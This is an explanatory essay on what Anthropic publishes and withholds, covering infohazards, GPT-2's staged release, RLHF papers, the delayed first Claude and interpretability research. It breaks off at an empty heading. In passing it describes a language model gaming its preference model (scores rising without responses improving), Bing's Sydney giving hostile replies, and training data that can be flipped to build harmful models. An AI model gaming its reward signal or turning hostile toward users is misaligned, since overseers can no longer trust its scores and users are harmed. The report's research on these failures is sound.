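# What Anthropic publishes and what it withholds: research, training methods and hazardous details

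## The stated policy and the reasons behind it

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company founded in 2021 by former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It develops Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write, answer questions and carry out tasks. Its publications include papers on how to make models safer, studies of what goes on inside them, and long reports on the risks they might pose. Anthropic generally does not publish research that would make AI systems more capable, reveals little about the data and methods behind Claude, and removes dangerous details from its safety papers.

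Anthropic says it withholds some research for safety reasons. But an AI company also has commercial reasons to keep secrets, and outsiders can't easily tell which kind of reason applies. To judge a particular case, they need to know what Anthropic has said its policy is, where the reasoning behind it came from, and how much the policy leaves open.

### Information hazards and three reasons for secrecy

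A dangerous truth is usually called an information hazard, or "infohazard". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes false information, such as bad medical advice, which can also kill people but needs a different remedy.

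Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by what spreads, which can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or just a general idea. A capable physicist who hears that fission can power a bomb may be able to work out the rest, and showing that something is possible can lead others to copy it. Drawing attention to information that is already public can also do harm, because an attacker with many options learns which one worries the experts. So a company can give away a dangerous idea even if it deletes the data from a paper or never writes one.

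Anthropic could have three reasons for withholding a finding. The first is acceleration, because the finding would help other developers build stronger models sooner. The second is misuse, because it would help someone do harm, for example with a pathogen or a software flaw. The third is commercial, because competitors would profit from it.

All three reasons fit loosely into Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards. The commercial reason matches "competitiveness hazard", the risk that a rival learns something and gains at your expense. Misuse is close to "enemy hazard", and acceleration is close to "development hazard", in which progress in a field gives people new powers that turn out badly no matter who holds them. The fit is loose because a technology that many kinds of people could abuse also counts as a development hazard. More importantly, the catalogue counts lost business as a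 hazard, so a company that says it withheld something as an information hazard has not yet said whom the information would hurt.

Of the three, acceleration is the least intuitive, since it isn't obvious why a careful developer would mind others making progress too. Bostrom explained the logic with a military example. A country far ahead in weapons technology may be able to keep only about one generation of weapons secret. If it invents faster, its lead doesn't grow, because the enemy picks up each generation in turn, and both sides just get weapons that make war more destructive sooner. Such a country may do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. Someone who thinks about AI models this way will see harm in publishing a training method even if no one with bad intentions ever reads it.

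A single fact often falls under all three headings. If a laboratory publishes a way to train a model of a given ability at half the usual cost, every other developer can spend the same budget on a stronger model. A group that wants a model without safeguards, perhaps to help with cyberattacks, can now afford one, and competitors can cut their prices. If the laboratory keeps the method secret, an outsider can't tell which of these considerations decided the matter. The reasons for withholding other facts are easier to infer. Instructions for culturing a dangerous microbe are worth almost nothing to a rival AI company, so the reason for keeping them secret is probably safety. A supplier's discount interests only competitors, which suggests a commercial reason.

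But Bostrom thought that in many cases the right response to an information hazard is to do nothing, because the benefits of open information are so large. He also warned that rules restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on such rules.

### The precedent of GPT-2

Several of Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI in early 2019, when it publicly withheld an AI system on safety grounds. OpenAI's charter had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). On 14 February, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. Citing concerns about malicious use, it declined to release the trained model. It released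 a much smaller version instead and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure.

OpenAI feared that the model could be used for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media, according to its own account of the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Jack Clark, one of the paper's co-authors, was then OpenAI's policy director and later co-founded Anthropic. The February model had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI released a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. MIT Technology Review reported in 2019 that OpenAI had adopted this "staged release" only in May, as a revision of its first decision.

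During those nine months OpenAI monitored forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns, and it arranged for four universities and institutes to study the model. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse but no sign of anyone carrying it out, and the people discussing it showed little technical skill. They attributed the discussions to press coverage of the announcement. This is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, since OpenAI's warning had itself drawn attention to the danger. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was limited, because states and organised criminals are much harder to observe than people on public forums.

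Meanwhile, students at Brown University published a model similar to OpenAI's, partly to show that it could be done. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, built his own replica and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that obscurity was no longer workable, because OpenAI had already described the model and motivated people could reproduce it.

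Critics had objected from the start. The digital-rights group EFF complained that same February that OpenAI had hinted at danger without giving evidence. Five years later Clark, by then at Anthropic, agreed with much of this criticism. In *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2024) wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had occurred, but mostly with far better systems, long after he had expected it, and with smaller effects so far. Probably the most disruptive use was one OpenAI had not listed, the mass production of low-grade text to earn money online. OpenAI had tested how synthetic news articles compared with real ones but had run no such experiment on impersonation, and Clark thought gaps like this made the warnings harder to trust.

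Clark also suspected that withholding GPT-2 had backfired. He wrote that fewer people would have replicated it if OpenAI had released it as open source, since some did so to prove OpenAI wrong. Replication also became much cheaper. A public estimate put GPT-2's training cost at about $50,000 in 2019, and Clark estimated it at about $250 in 2024, a 200-fold fall. He doubled both figures to be safe, which doesn't change the ratio.

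The remark about replications is a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and nobody can check it. The cost figures are rough too, but they weaken the case for withholding more. If they are anywhere near right, a developer who withholds a model gains some time and little else. The value of that time depends on how people use it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that some researchers still recommend releasing models in stages, but it also recounts how the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its developer first offered hosted access.

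In 2019, OpenAI published a paper on its method but held back the model because it worried about misuse. Anthropic came to do roughly the reverse, selling access to its models while withholding its methods. The reason it gives is that publishing them could speed up AI development.

### "Core views on AI safety"

Anthropic set out the policy in *Core views on AI safety*, an essay about its strategy published on 8 March 2023. The company believed that safety research needs "frontier" models, the most capable of their day, because some dangers may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. But building such models may also hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, which Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to avoid. It also did not want to be so cautious that safety-minded researchers only ever worked with systems far behind the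 frontier.

Anthropic's publication rule makes sense as one way to handle this dilemma. The company builds strong models but says little about how it does so. In the same essay, Anthropic named training data, computing power and better algorithms as three ingredients of AI progress. Algorithms are by far the easiest of these to give away, because a few pages are enough to describe one.

The rule itself sits inside a classification of the company's research. Anthropic distinguished three types:

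- **Capabilities** research aims to make AI systems generally better at any sort of task, from writing to game playing. Work that makes language models more efficient, or that improves reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), belongs here.
- **Alignment capabilities** research develops new ways of training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. The examples include RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Another is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.
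- **Alignment science** tests whether models really are aligned and how well the training methods work. It covers interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and red-teaming, the deliberate search for ways to make a model misbehave.

Anthropic compared the two alignment categories to a "blue team" that builds defences and a "red team" that looks for holes in them.

The sentence about publishing applies only to the first category. Anthropic wrote that it "generally" does not publish capabilities work, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, which the company did not describe. The stated reason is only about speed. Anthropic did not say that any particular finding was dangerous in the wrong hands, and it did not have to, because on this view even a harmless-looking gain in efficiency does harm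 by speeding up the field. The claim is very hard to test, because outsiders can't see the unpublished work and nobody can measure how much faster the rest of the field would have moved with it. The category also contains the findings that competitors would most like to have.

Anthropic also said it aims to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", even where it publishes nothing. It gave the example of the first version of Claude, which it trained in 2022 and at first kept for research. The reasoning is the same as in Bostrom's idea hazard. If a company shows that a model can do something new, its rivals learn that it is possible and may need little more to copy it. This commitment is weak because a company can be thoughtful about a demonstration and still go ahead with it, so it is hard to imagine an event that would clearly break the commitment.

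*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues that cites Anthropic's essay, uses a hypothetical case to explain what the public would gain if the rule worked as intended. In this case, 90% of the groups trying to build very powerful AI are careful. The remaining 10% may still be the most likely to scale up and deploy a dangerous system, and open publication helps them as much as anyone. Publishing is also irreversible, whereas a laboratory that withholds its research can always publish later. But withholding research denies outside researchers the chance to find flaws, and it concentrates power in a few firms, which is tolerable only if those firms behave responsibly.

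Wasil and colleagues also observed that AI companies often have commercial reasons to publish, since good papers attract investors and talented researchers. This complicates the cynical reading of Anthropic's silence, because a company that withholds a strong result gives up some of these benefits, even if it also protects an advantage.

It is harder to separate the categories, because Anthropic sorts research by its aim and a technique with one aim can have several effects. RLHF made chatbots far more pleasant to use and therefore far easier to sell, and people who work on AI safety have long argued about whether it was safety research at all. Anthropic maintained that it was, because later safety methods built on it, it made models more useful as assistants in alignment research, and it might show other developers that work on safety pays. These are fair points, but RLHF also made models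 better at the tasks people gave them, which is close to Anthropic's own definition of capabilities research. Anthropic chooses the label for each project, and under the rule in the essay, whether it publishes the work depends largely on that label.

### Olah's reply and what it leaves out

A reader raised this difficulty in an online discussion of the essay. The reader observed that much of Claude's value seemed to come from RLHF and related methods, so in holding Claude back the company had apparently treated alignment work as too risky to share. The reader asked whether the company shouldn't then draw a more cautious line, and added that academics had just designed a cheaper kind of model and credited interpretability research for inspiration, so even alignment science could speed up AI development.

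Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who works on interpretability, wrote in reply that Anthropic does not regard any area of research as safe to publish across the board. It considers each release individually, weighing the expected benefit for safety against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and has a formal infohazard review for difficult cases. He declined to discuss in detail what the company considers safe to publish because he did not think that would be responsible.

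Olah's account describes a fuller policy than the essay does, and in some ways a different one. In the essay, the type of research more or less decides whether it gets published. On Olah's account, a safety paper can fail the test and a capabilities paper can in principle pass it. The only risk he mentioned was acceleration. He didn't mention commercial harm or misuse, although most people would expect an infohazard review to cover misuse.

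His refusal to go into detail is partly justified. If Anthropic listed the findings it considers too dangerous to publish, rivals and attackers would know what to look for. But this is a reason to withhold only the criteria, not the names of the reviewers, which nobody could use to train a stronger model or make a weapon.

Olah did not say who weighs the safety benefit of publishing against the acceleration it might cause. The decision might rest with a committee, a research lead or the chief executive, and people responsible for sales might or might not have a vote. He also gave no threshold for how much safety benefit outweighs a given amount of acceleration. He described the test as a way to decide when Anthropic may publish, and did not say that it must publish safety work that passes. A paper could pass and still go unpublished because nobody has time to finish it, or because a competitor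 would find it useful. This matters to critics who want the company to release more of its safety research.

A laboratory could reasonably settle these details in public. Wasil and colleagues proposed that AI developers set up review boards with members from their safety and security teams, fill in a questionnaire on catastrophic risk before each publication, and store withheld findings in private, time-stamped archives. Such an archive would at least leave a record for someone to inspect later.

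Anthropic still had the essay on its website in July 2026. A limited search turned up no later restatement of the publication rule.

### More explicit rules elsewhere

Two smaller organisations in the same field had already written down much more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the theory of AI alignment. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decides to release them, usually because they expect a specific safety benefit.

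Soares worried mainly about acceleration, which he thought was hard to judge in advance. Some ideas resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors and makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing them is harmless. Others resemble probability theory, which was central to the development of machine learning even though an engineer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. MIRI could not tell which kind its own insights would turn out to be, so it preferred long delays. Soares added that researchers think more freely when they needn't worry about the consequences of sharing an idea. He expected the policy to hurt recruitment, feedback and funding. Clark, still at OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful, if only because it would generate data on what happens when an organisation does this.

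Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, adopted more detailed procedures. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, had earlier kept his copy of GPT-2 to himself. Under Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), every project is secret, private or public, and each secret project has a written list of the people who know about it. Leahy, the named coordinator, has access to everything. Anyone may ask to start a project as a secret, and the coordinator must justify a refusal. Before private work becomes public, all members of the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders have to agree. Anyone who leaks on purpose loses their job, including senior leaders. The policy is strict because secrets are hard to keep in a group. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is about 21% (0.95^30).

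Conjecture also gave five examples of what it presumes to be hazardous. The first is code that trains networks faster, and the last is the mere fact that the company is interested in a known technique for doing so. The rest of its document is mostly procedure and leaves the people in charge to judge what counts as dangerous. In that respect it is fairly similar to Olah's reply. Conjecture and MIRI both favour secrecy much more than Anthropic, which regularly publishes safety papers. MIRI also had no product whose sales a published paper could hurt.

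Still, outsiders can tell from these documents who has the burden of proof. At MIRI it is whoever wants to publish, and at Conjecture it is a coordinator who wants to refuse secrecy. Conjecture also limited its policy to information that would advance AI capabilities, explicitly excluding public-relations and reputational hazards. Neither Olah's reply nor the essay's sentence on capabilities research sets a similar limit.

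## Preference-training papers and the first Claude, 2021 to 2023

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the first hard case for Anthropic's distinction between safety and capabilities research. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic published two long papers on this kind of training, along with a large dataset. In 2022 it also trained the first version of Claude but held back its release until March 2023.

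### How preference training works

A language model that has only learned from a large body of text is good at continuing text, which isn't the same as answering a question well. Developers would like to train it towards good answers, but nobody can write down a formula for one. People can usually say which of two answers they prefer, however, and RLHF builds on that. The version Anthropic described in 2022 has four steps:

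1. A paid worker chats with the model. At each turn the model offers two replies, and the worker picks the more helpful one.
2. A separate model, called a reward model or preference model, learns to predict these choices. It reads a conversation and gives the latest reply a score. If two replies differ in score by Δ, the predicted chance that people will prefer the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e^−Δ). A gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%.
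3. The language model writes replies to many prompts, and the preference model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring replies more often.
4. Workers chat with the improved model, and their new choices go into the next round of training.

The same procedure can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Workers try to provoke it into harmful replies and mark the worse reply in each pair, and the developer trains the model to avoid such replies. So whether RLHF makes a model safer or just more obliging depends largely on what the developer asks the workers to look for.

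### What the two papers released

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues started with simple methods for making an assistant helpful, honest and harmless. They used seven language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. One method was to put 14 invented conversations, in which an assistant behaves well, before the user's question. This made the models better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless of two replies. It seemed to confuse the small models, which got worse at other tasks, but the large models performed about as well as before.

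Askell and colleagues studied the preference models that the reinforcement learning step depends on, but did not yet run that step. They found that training a model to rank answers worked much better than training it to imitate good ones when quality came in degrees, as with summaries, but brought little gain when answers were either right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests. They also found that they needed fewer human comparisons if they first trained the preference model on public data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia that already reflected people's preferences.

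Anthropic shared the invented conversations, the instructions for its contractors and the test questions. The paper also gives each model's size and shape and the amount of text it was trained on, 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Anthropic discloses less than this about Claude today. The paper describes the text only in outline, as mostly filtered web pages and internet books, with about 10% Python code.

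In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues applied the full RLHF procedure to models in the same range of sizes. They collected about 162,000 human comparisons, mostly of replies from 52-billion-parameter models.

| What the workers chatted with | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
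| A model trained to behave as if it had read the invented conversations | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with an early preference model choosing among drafts, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| A series of RLHF models, updated about once a week | 22,000 | none |

These choices reflect the taste of a fairly small group. At one stage, about 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic told the workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

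Researchers had often asked whether this kind of training would reduce a model's general ability, which they call an "alignment tax". Bai and colleagues found such a loss only in models below about 10 billion parameters. After RLHF, their two largest models did better than before on standard tests of language and knowledge when given only a question, and about as well as before when also given a few worked examples. RLHF also made models already trained on code better at programming. Workers preferred the best model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warned that many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions".

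The paper also reported limits of the method. The language model is trained to score highly on the preference model, which only estimates what people want, so its scores can rise without its responses improving. To measure this problem, Bai and colleagues split their data in half and trained a preference model on each half. They then trained a language model against one preference model and scored its responses with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the preference model used in training gave higher scores than the independent one. Developers now routinely use preference training to build chatbots, but few researchers think it would be enough to align much more capable models, because people can't penalise errors they fail to notice.

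The result on general ability matters most for the question of publishing, because it meant that a company could get a better product by training a large model to behave better. Bai and colleagues drew this conclusion themselves, writing that aligned models would probably be "more user-friendly and deployable" than raw ones.

### The case for sharing the data

Anthropic released the helpfulness comparisons with the paper and promised the harmlessness data for later. It describes both sets as intended for research, especially research on making models less harmful. In August 2026, AIKosh, an Indian government data portal, offered the collection on its page *Anthropic HH-RLHF* under the MIT licence, which also allows commercial use.

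Bai and colleagues explained this openness by arguing that researchers could deal with safety failures only if they could check each other's results, and that sharing data was the easiest way to start. They complained that other alignment researchers didn't usually share theirs. They also worried that companies would treat alignment as a commercial "moat", an advantage that keeps competitors out, and that safety would suffer across the field. They proposed keeping alignment datasets separate from commercial data and sharing them openly. This position was easier to take in April 2022, when Anthropic had no chatbot on sale, than it would be a year later.

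Bai and colleagues accepted that language models can be used for harm, but thought "no such argument can be made for alignment data". This seems too strong, given what else the paper says. A few paragraphs later, it notes that anyone who can train a model to be harmless can "flip the sign" and train a harmful one, as researchers working with GPT-2 had once done by accident. Bai and colleagues also found that it was much easier to elicit harmful behaviour from models trained only to be helpful, and Anthropic released the helpfulness half of the data first. Still, the extra danger was probably small, because anyone misusing the comparison data would have needed a capable language model to train on it, and Anthropic didn't supply one.

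Anthropic did not release the weights of any of these models, their pretraining text, or the software it had built for reinforcement learning on large models. The published method was genuine but incomplete because, as Bai and colleagues acknowledged, this kind of training depends on many "tweaks and tricks" found by experiment. The paper comes closest to giving a reason for withholding the weights in its remark about language models and harm, which concerns misuse and doesn't mention slowing down competitors.

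### Holding back the first Claude

Anthropic said it withheld Claude to avoid accelerating AI development. The company dates the training of the first version to spring 2022, while Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile of the company, that training ended that summer. Anthropic then had about 50 employees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, knew that releasing Claude could make the company rich and famous, but he feared a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so he held it back for more safety testing. About three months later, on 30 November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January.

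Anthropic opened Claude to outside users in a closed beta in late 2022, after which businesses such as Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo tried it, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches Claude, a Chatbot To Rival OpenAI's ChatGPT*. The company kept publishing methods in the meantime, including *Constitutional AI* (2022) in December. It released Claude more widely on 14 March 2023 with *Introducing Claude* (2023), six days after the essay that set out its publication rule.

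In that essay Anthropic said it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had become smaller. In a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, Amodei instead said that Anthropic waited until someone else had released a model, and that once the arms race had started "now we can release our model". Both explanations fit the events, but they imply different rules. Under the first, a much stronger model should stay private even after a race has begun, while under the second any rival's launch is enough to justify a release. Outsiders can't tell how large the gap was in 2022 or in March 2023, and "smaller" suggests that Claude may still have been somewhat ahead.

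A lack of infrastructure may also explain part of the delay. At the launch, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had spent several months investing in the infrastructure to serve its models and was now confident it could meet demand. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic was a start-up of 50 people and might not have managed a large public release even if it had wanted one.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is better evidence of sincerity than most of its secrecy. Hiding a training method serves both safety and profit, but with Claude the two conflicted. Amodei said on the podcast that the delay was "very commercially expensive" and had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, and Perrigo estimated that it had probably cost billions. According to Inside Retail, Anthropic then spent about three years catching up with OpenAI. Nobody knew in mid-2022 how popular ChatGPT would be,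 so Amodei knowingly gave up less than these accounts suggest. The delay also helped Anthropic's reputation. Many people who work on AI safety took it as a sign that the company would put safety before money, and Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper that praised it as a costly signal of restraint.

Whether the delay slowed anything down is less certain. Amodei estimates that "probably the world gained a few months". ChatGPT arrived about three months after his decision, or perhaps six months after the spring, so a few months is close to the most the world could have gained. His estimate also assumes that Claude would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did. One participant in an online discussion of Anthropic's essay gave about a 30% chance that word of Claude had reached OpenAI and prompted it to build ChatGPT, in which case keeping Claude private would have achieved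 even less. Inside Retail does report that OpenAI's staff suddenly had to ship ChatGPT in two weeks.

### The dispute over publishing

Anthropic is right that later safety methods built on RLHF. *Constitutional AI* started from assistants that the company had trained with RLHF to be helpful. But critics thought RLHF had done more for the chatbot industry than for safety research.

Paul Christiano, who had led much of the early RLHF work at OpenAI, answered them in early 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that safety researchers cause only a small share of AI progress, because there are few of them and they aren't trying to speed it up. He also thought RLHF had so far added little to revenue, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

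A critic replied that ChatGPT had just shown the opposite. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had been available for well over a year without attracting similar attention. He guessed that ChatGPT's success was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano attributed that success mainly to ChatGPT being built for conversation and easy to try, and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become. He estimated that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT brought powerful AI only one to four weeks closer.

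Both men were guessing from weak evidence. OpenAI had released two versions of GPT-3, one trained on highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF, and Christiano thought the difference between them was modest. But the later version may have differed in other ways. The critic pointed to Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, Sydney, whose hostile replies made it a poor product. He took this as a sign that nothing could replace RLHF, but he was relying on someone else's guess that Microsoft had not used it.

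They also disagreed about what would have happened without the safety researchers who developed RLHF. The critic said that if companies would have adopted RLHF anyway, the researchers did no good by developing it, and if companies wouldn't have, the researchers were to blame for the acceleration. Christiano answered that most research only makes things happen sooner, and that this can matter a lot. He is right that the critic's two options aren't the only ones. But the same reasoning applies to harm, so it doesn't justify counting RLHF's early benefits while dismissing its early harms.

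The simplest defence of Anthropic's papers is that they gave away little that wasn't already public. OpenAI researchers had published work on learning from human preferences since 2017, and shortly before Anthropic's 2022 paper they described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF to follow instructions. A developer could therefore have copied the basic method without Anthropic's paper. In that paper, Bai and colleagues discussed InstructGPT at some length and listed what they had added, such as training for harmlessness, weekly model updates and a closer study of how results change with model size.

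The defence is weaker for two other things Anthropic made public: the dataset, which let other developers make a first attempt without hiring and managing their own workers, and the finding that large models lose no capability from the training. Results like this finding may well have encouraged developers to invest in safety, as Anthropic hoped. But any developer who adopts safety training because it improves the product also ends up with a better product to sell.

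The researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were not entirely separate groups. Amodei had been Christiano's manager at OpenAI in 2017 and had persuaded him to use real human feedback from the start. OpenAI's earlier publication is a fair defence of what Anthropic did in 2022, but a weaker defence of its founders' part in the whole history.

Whether it made sense to publish the method and hold back the product depends a good deal on who was right about ChatGPT. If Christiano was right, a convenient chatbot available to millions of people set off the race, technical papers for specialists did little harm by comparison, and Anthropic was right to be more careful with Claude than with its papers. If RLHF itself made chatbots worth selling, as the critic believed, the papers and the data deserved at least as much caution as the product.

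## Interpretability papers: open methods, undisclosed models

Interpretability researchers study how a neural network turns an input into an output. They look for the parts of the network that represent a concept or carry out a step, and often alter them to see whether the output changes as expected. Anthropic counts this work as alignment science, so its rule against publishing capabilities research doesn't cover it. In December 2026 Anthropic's *Research* page listed 35 posts from the interpretability team.

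Publishing interpretability research is a borderline case, because someone who understands how a network does something may be able to design one that does it better. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a page on a Stanford University website, argues that sustained study of the attention mechanism, a component of language models, has already led to many fundamental improvements. The best-documented example involving Anthropic began with a paper on attention.

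### From induction heads to a new architecture

Most large language models are transformers, a type of network built around attention. As a transformer processes each token of a text, attention copies information from the relevant earlier tokens. Each layer has several "heads" that do this in parallel.

In *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* (March 2022), Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described attention heads that continue repeated patterns. Suppose "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again. A head in one layer labels each token with the token before it, so "Lovelace" carries the label "Ada". The induction head, in a later layer, matches the second "Ada" to that label and makes the model more likely to write "Lovelace" next. Olsson and colleagues argued that such heads may account for most of a transformer's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt without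 further training.

Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation that attention requires. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of the text, but in 2022 they were clearly worse at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) investigates why.

Fu and colleagues mainly borrowed a way of testing models from Anthropic's work. They gave small two-layer models two artificial tasks that Olsson and colleagues had linked to learning from the prompt. In the induction head task, the model reads a string of 30 symbols and must recall which one followed a special marker. In associative recall, which Jimmy Ba and colleagues had used in 2016, it must look up the value that belongs to a given key. Models with attention succeeded at these tasks, but the older state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, failed. Fu and colleagues concluded that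 the older models were bad at remembering what came after a particular token and at comparing tokens across a text. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both.

| | Random guessing | Gated State Spaces | S4D | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head task (% correct) | 5.0 | 6.8 | 35.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Associative recall (% correct) | 25.0 | 78.0 | 86.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | – | 24.0 | 24.9 | 21.0 | 20.6 |

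The last row comes from larger models, with 12 layers and about 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 20 means roughly that it is choosing among 20 equally likely options. H3 closed 3.0 points of the 3.4-point perplexity gap between Gated State Spaces and the transformer.

That is a large gain, but only part of it is due to the induction heads paper. The paper helped Fu and colleagues see what was missing, and they built the fix from parts of earlier state space models and linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less compute. The gain also nearly disappears in the version they scaled up, a hybrid that keeps two ordinary attention layers. This hybrid reached a perplexity of 19.6, better than the transformer, but a hybrid built from the older Gated State Spaces reached 19.8. Their other headline result, that the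 hybrid generates text up to 2.4 times faster than a transformer, comes from the general design of state space models and has little to do with induction heads.

Olah's questioner was referring to Hyena, a cheaper kind of model that built on H3. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about the two architectures, quotes Hyena's acknowledgements, which list the induction heads paper among its inspirations. The post nevertheless said that neither architecture was likely to bring powerful AI much closer. In the comments, a researcher who had helped start the wider debate on publishing interpretability research added that, as far as he knew, no advance inspired by interpretability had lasted in state-of-the-art models.

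That summary was fair in 2023 but is now out of date. Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, later co-wrote Mamba, a state space architecture whose basic block derives partly from H3's. Companies including Nvidia have since released language models that mix Mamba layers with attention. Nobody can say how much later any of this would have happened without the induction heads paper. A reviewer at Anthropic in early 2022 would have had to foresee a use that appeared nine months later, in a type of model the paper didn't study.

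### The argument over publishing

H3 was one reason Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* Mechanistic interpretability is the more ambitious kind, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations in detail. They favoured publishing by default, because alignment is probably hard enough to need many people building on each other's work, and newcomers can't build on results that circulate only among friends. Researchers also check their findings more carefully when they know strangers will read them.

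They weighed this against three ways the research could speed up AI progress. A finding could improve a network directly, though they knew of no such case. It could inspire someone else's design, as with H3 and Hyena. Interpretability tools could also help developers see sooner whether a change to a model had worked. They acknowledged that most past progress had come from high-level ideas and trial and error, with very little help from interpretability.

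But Hobbhahn and Chan didn't find this record very reassuring. They thought that a tool's usefulness for capabilities probably grows in proportion to its usefulness for alignment. If so, interpretability had done little harm only because it wasn't yet very useful for either. They also expected a few findings to have most of the impact, which makes a series of harmless papers weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. They recommended showing risky work to a small trusted group first and publishing the rest widely. They advised the most caution for foundational insights about how networks function, less for methods of detecting something inside a model, and hardly any for further examples of a known kind of circuit.

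The researchers they consulted disagreed about how much this mattered. Neel Nanda, who wanted a large and thriving field, called "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard and thought worrying about indirect effects mostly paralyses people. Stephen Casper pointed out that techniques that make a network more interpretable usually make it perform worse. Lucius, who gave only a first name, thought proper alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that anyone who understood them that well could probably make them far stronger. Nate Soares of MIRI said that, given "magic coordination powers", he would have interpretability researchers share freely among themselves and keep their results from everyone else.

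Much of the disagreement in the comments was about the relative sizes of the interpretability and capabilities fields. One commenter argued that a published paper helps interpretability relatively more because far fewer people work on it. But the same imbalance can support the opposite conclusion, because most people who come across a widely shared paper will want to build better models. Which side is right depends on how much capabilities researchers can learn from a typical interpretability paper, and H3 is one of very few cases where anyone has checked.

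James Payor admired Anthropic's work on transformer circuits but thought it "pretty harmful to publish", and cited Hyena as an example of what it had inspired. He conceded that not much had happened yet in either direction. Other commenters disagreed about whether Anthropic's interpretability team was under pressure to help the rest of the company build stronger models. One was fairly sure it was, another thought the team chose its own research directions, and neither had inside evidence.

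Probably the best argument for openness comes from a writer known as 1a3orn, whom another commenter quoted at length. Software improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it, so secrecy would do a lot of harm if interpretability mostly needs good software. Secrecy would do much less harm if the field needed one big insight, which a small group could keep to itself, and people who favour secrecy tend to imagine that this is the case. 1a3orn would accept AI capabilities arriving six months early in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their own models. This argument supports sharing tools more than sharing details of any particular model, and Anthropic has increasingly divided its disclosures that way.

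### What the papers disclose about the models

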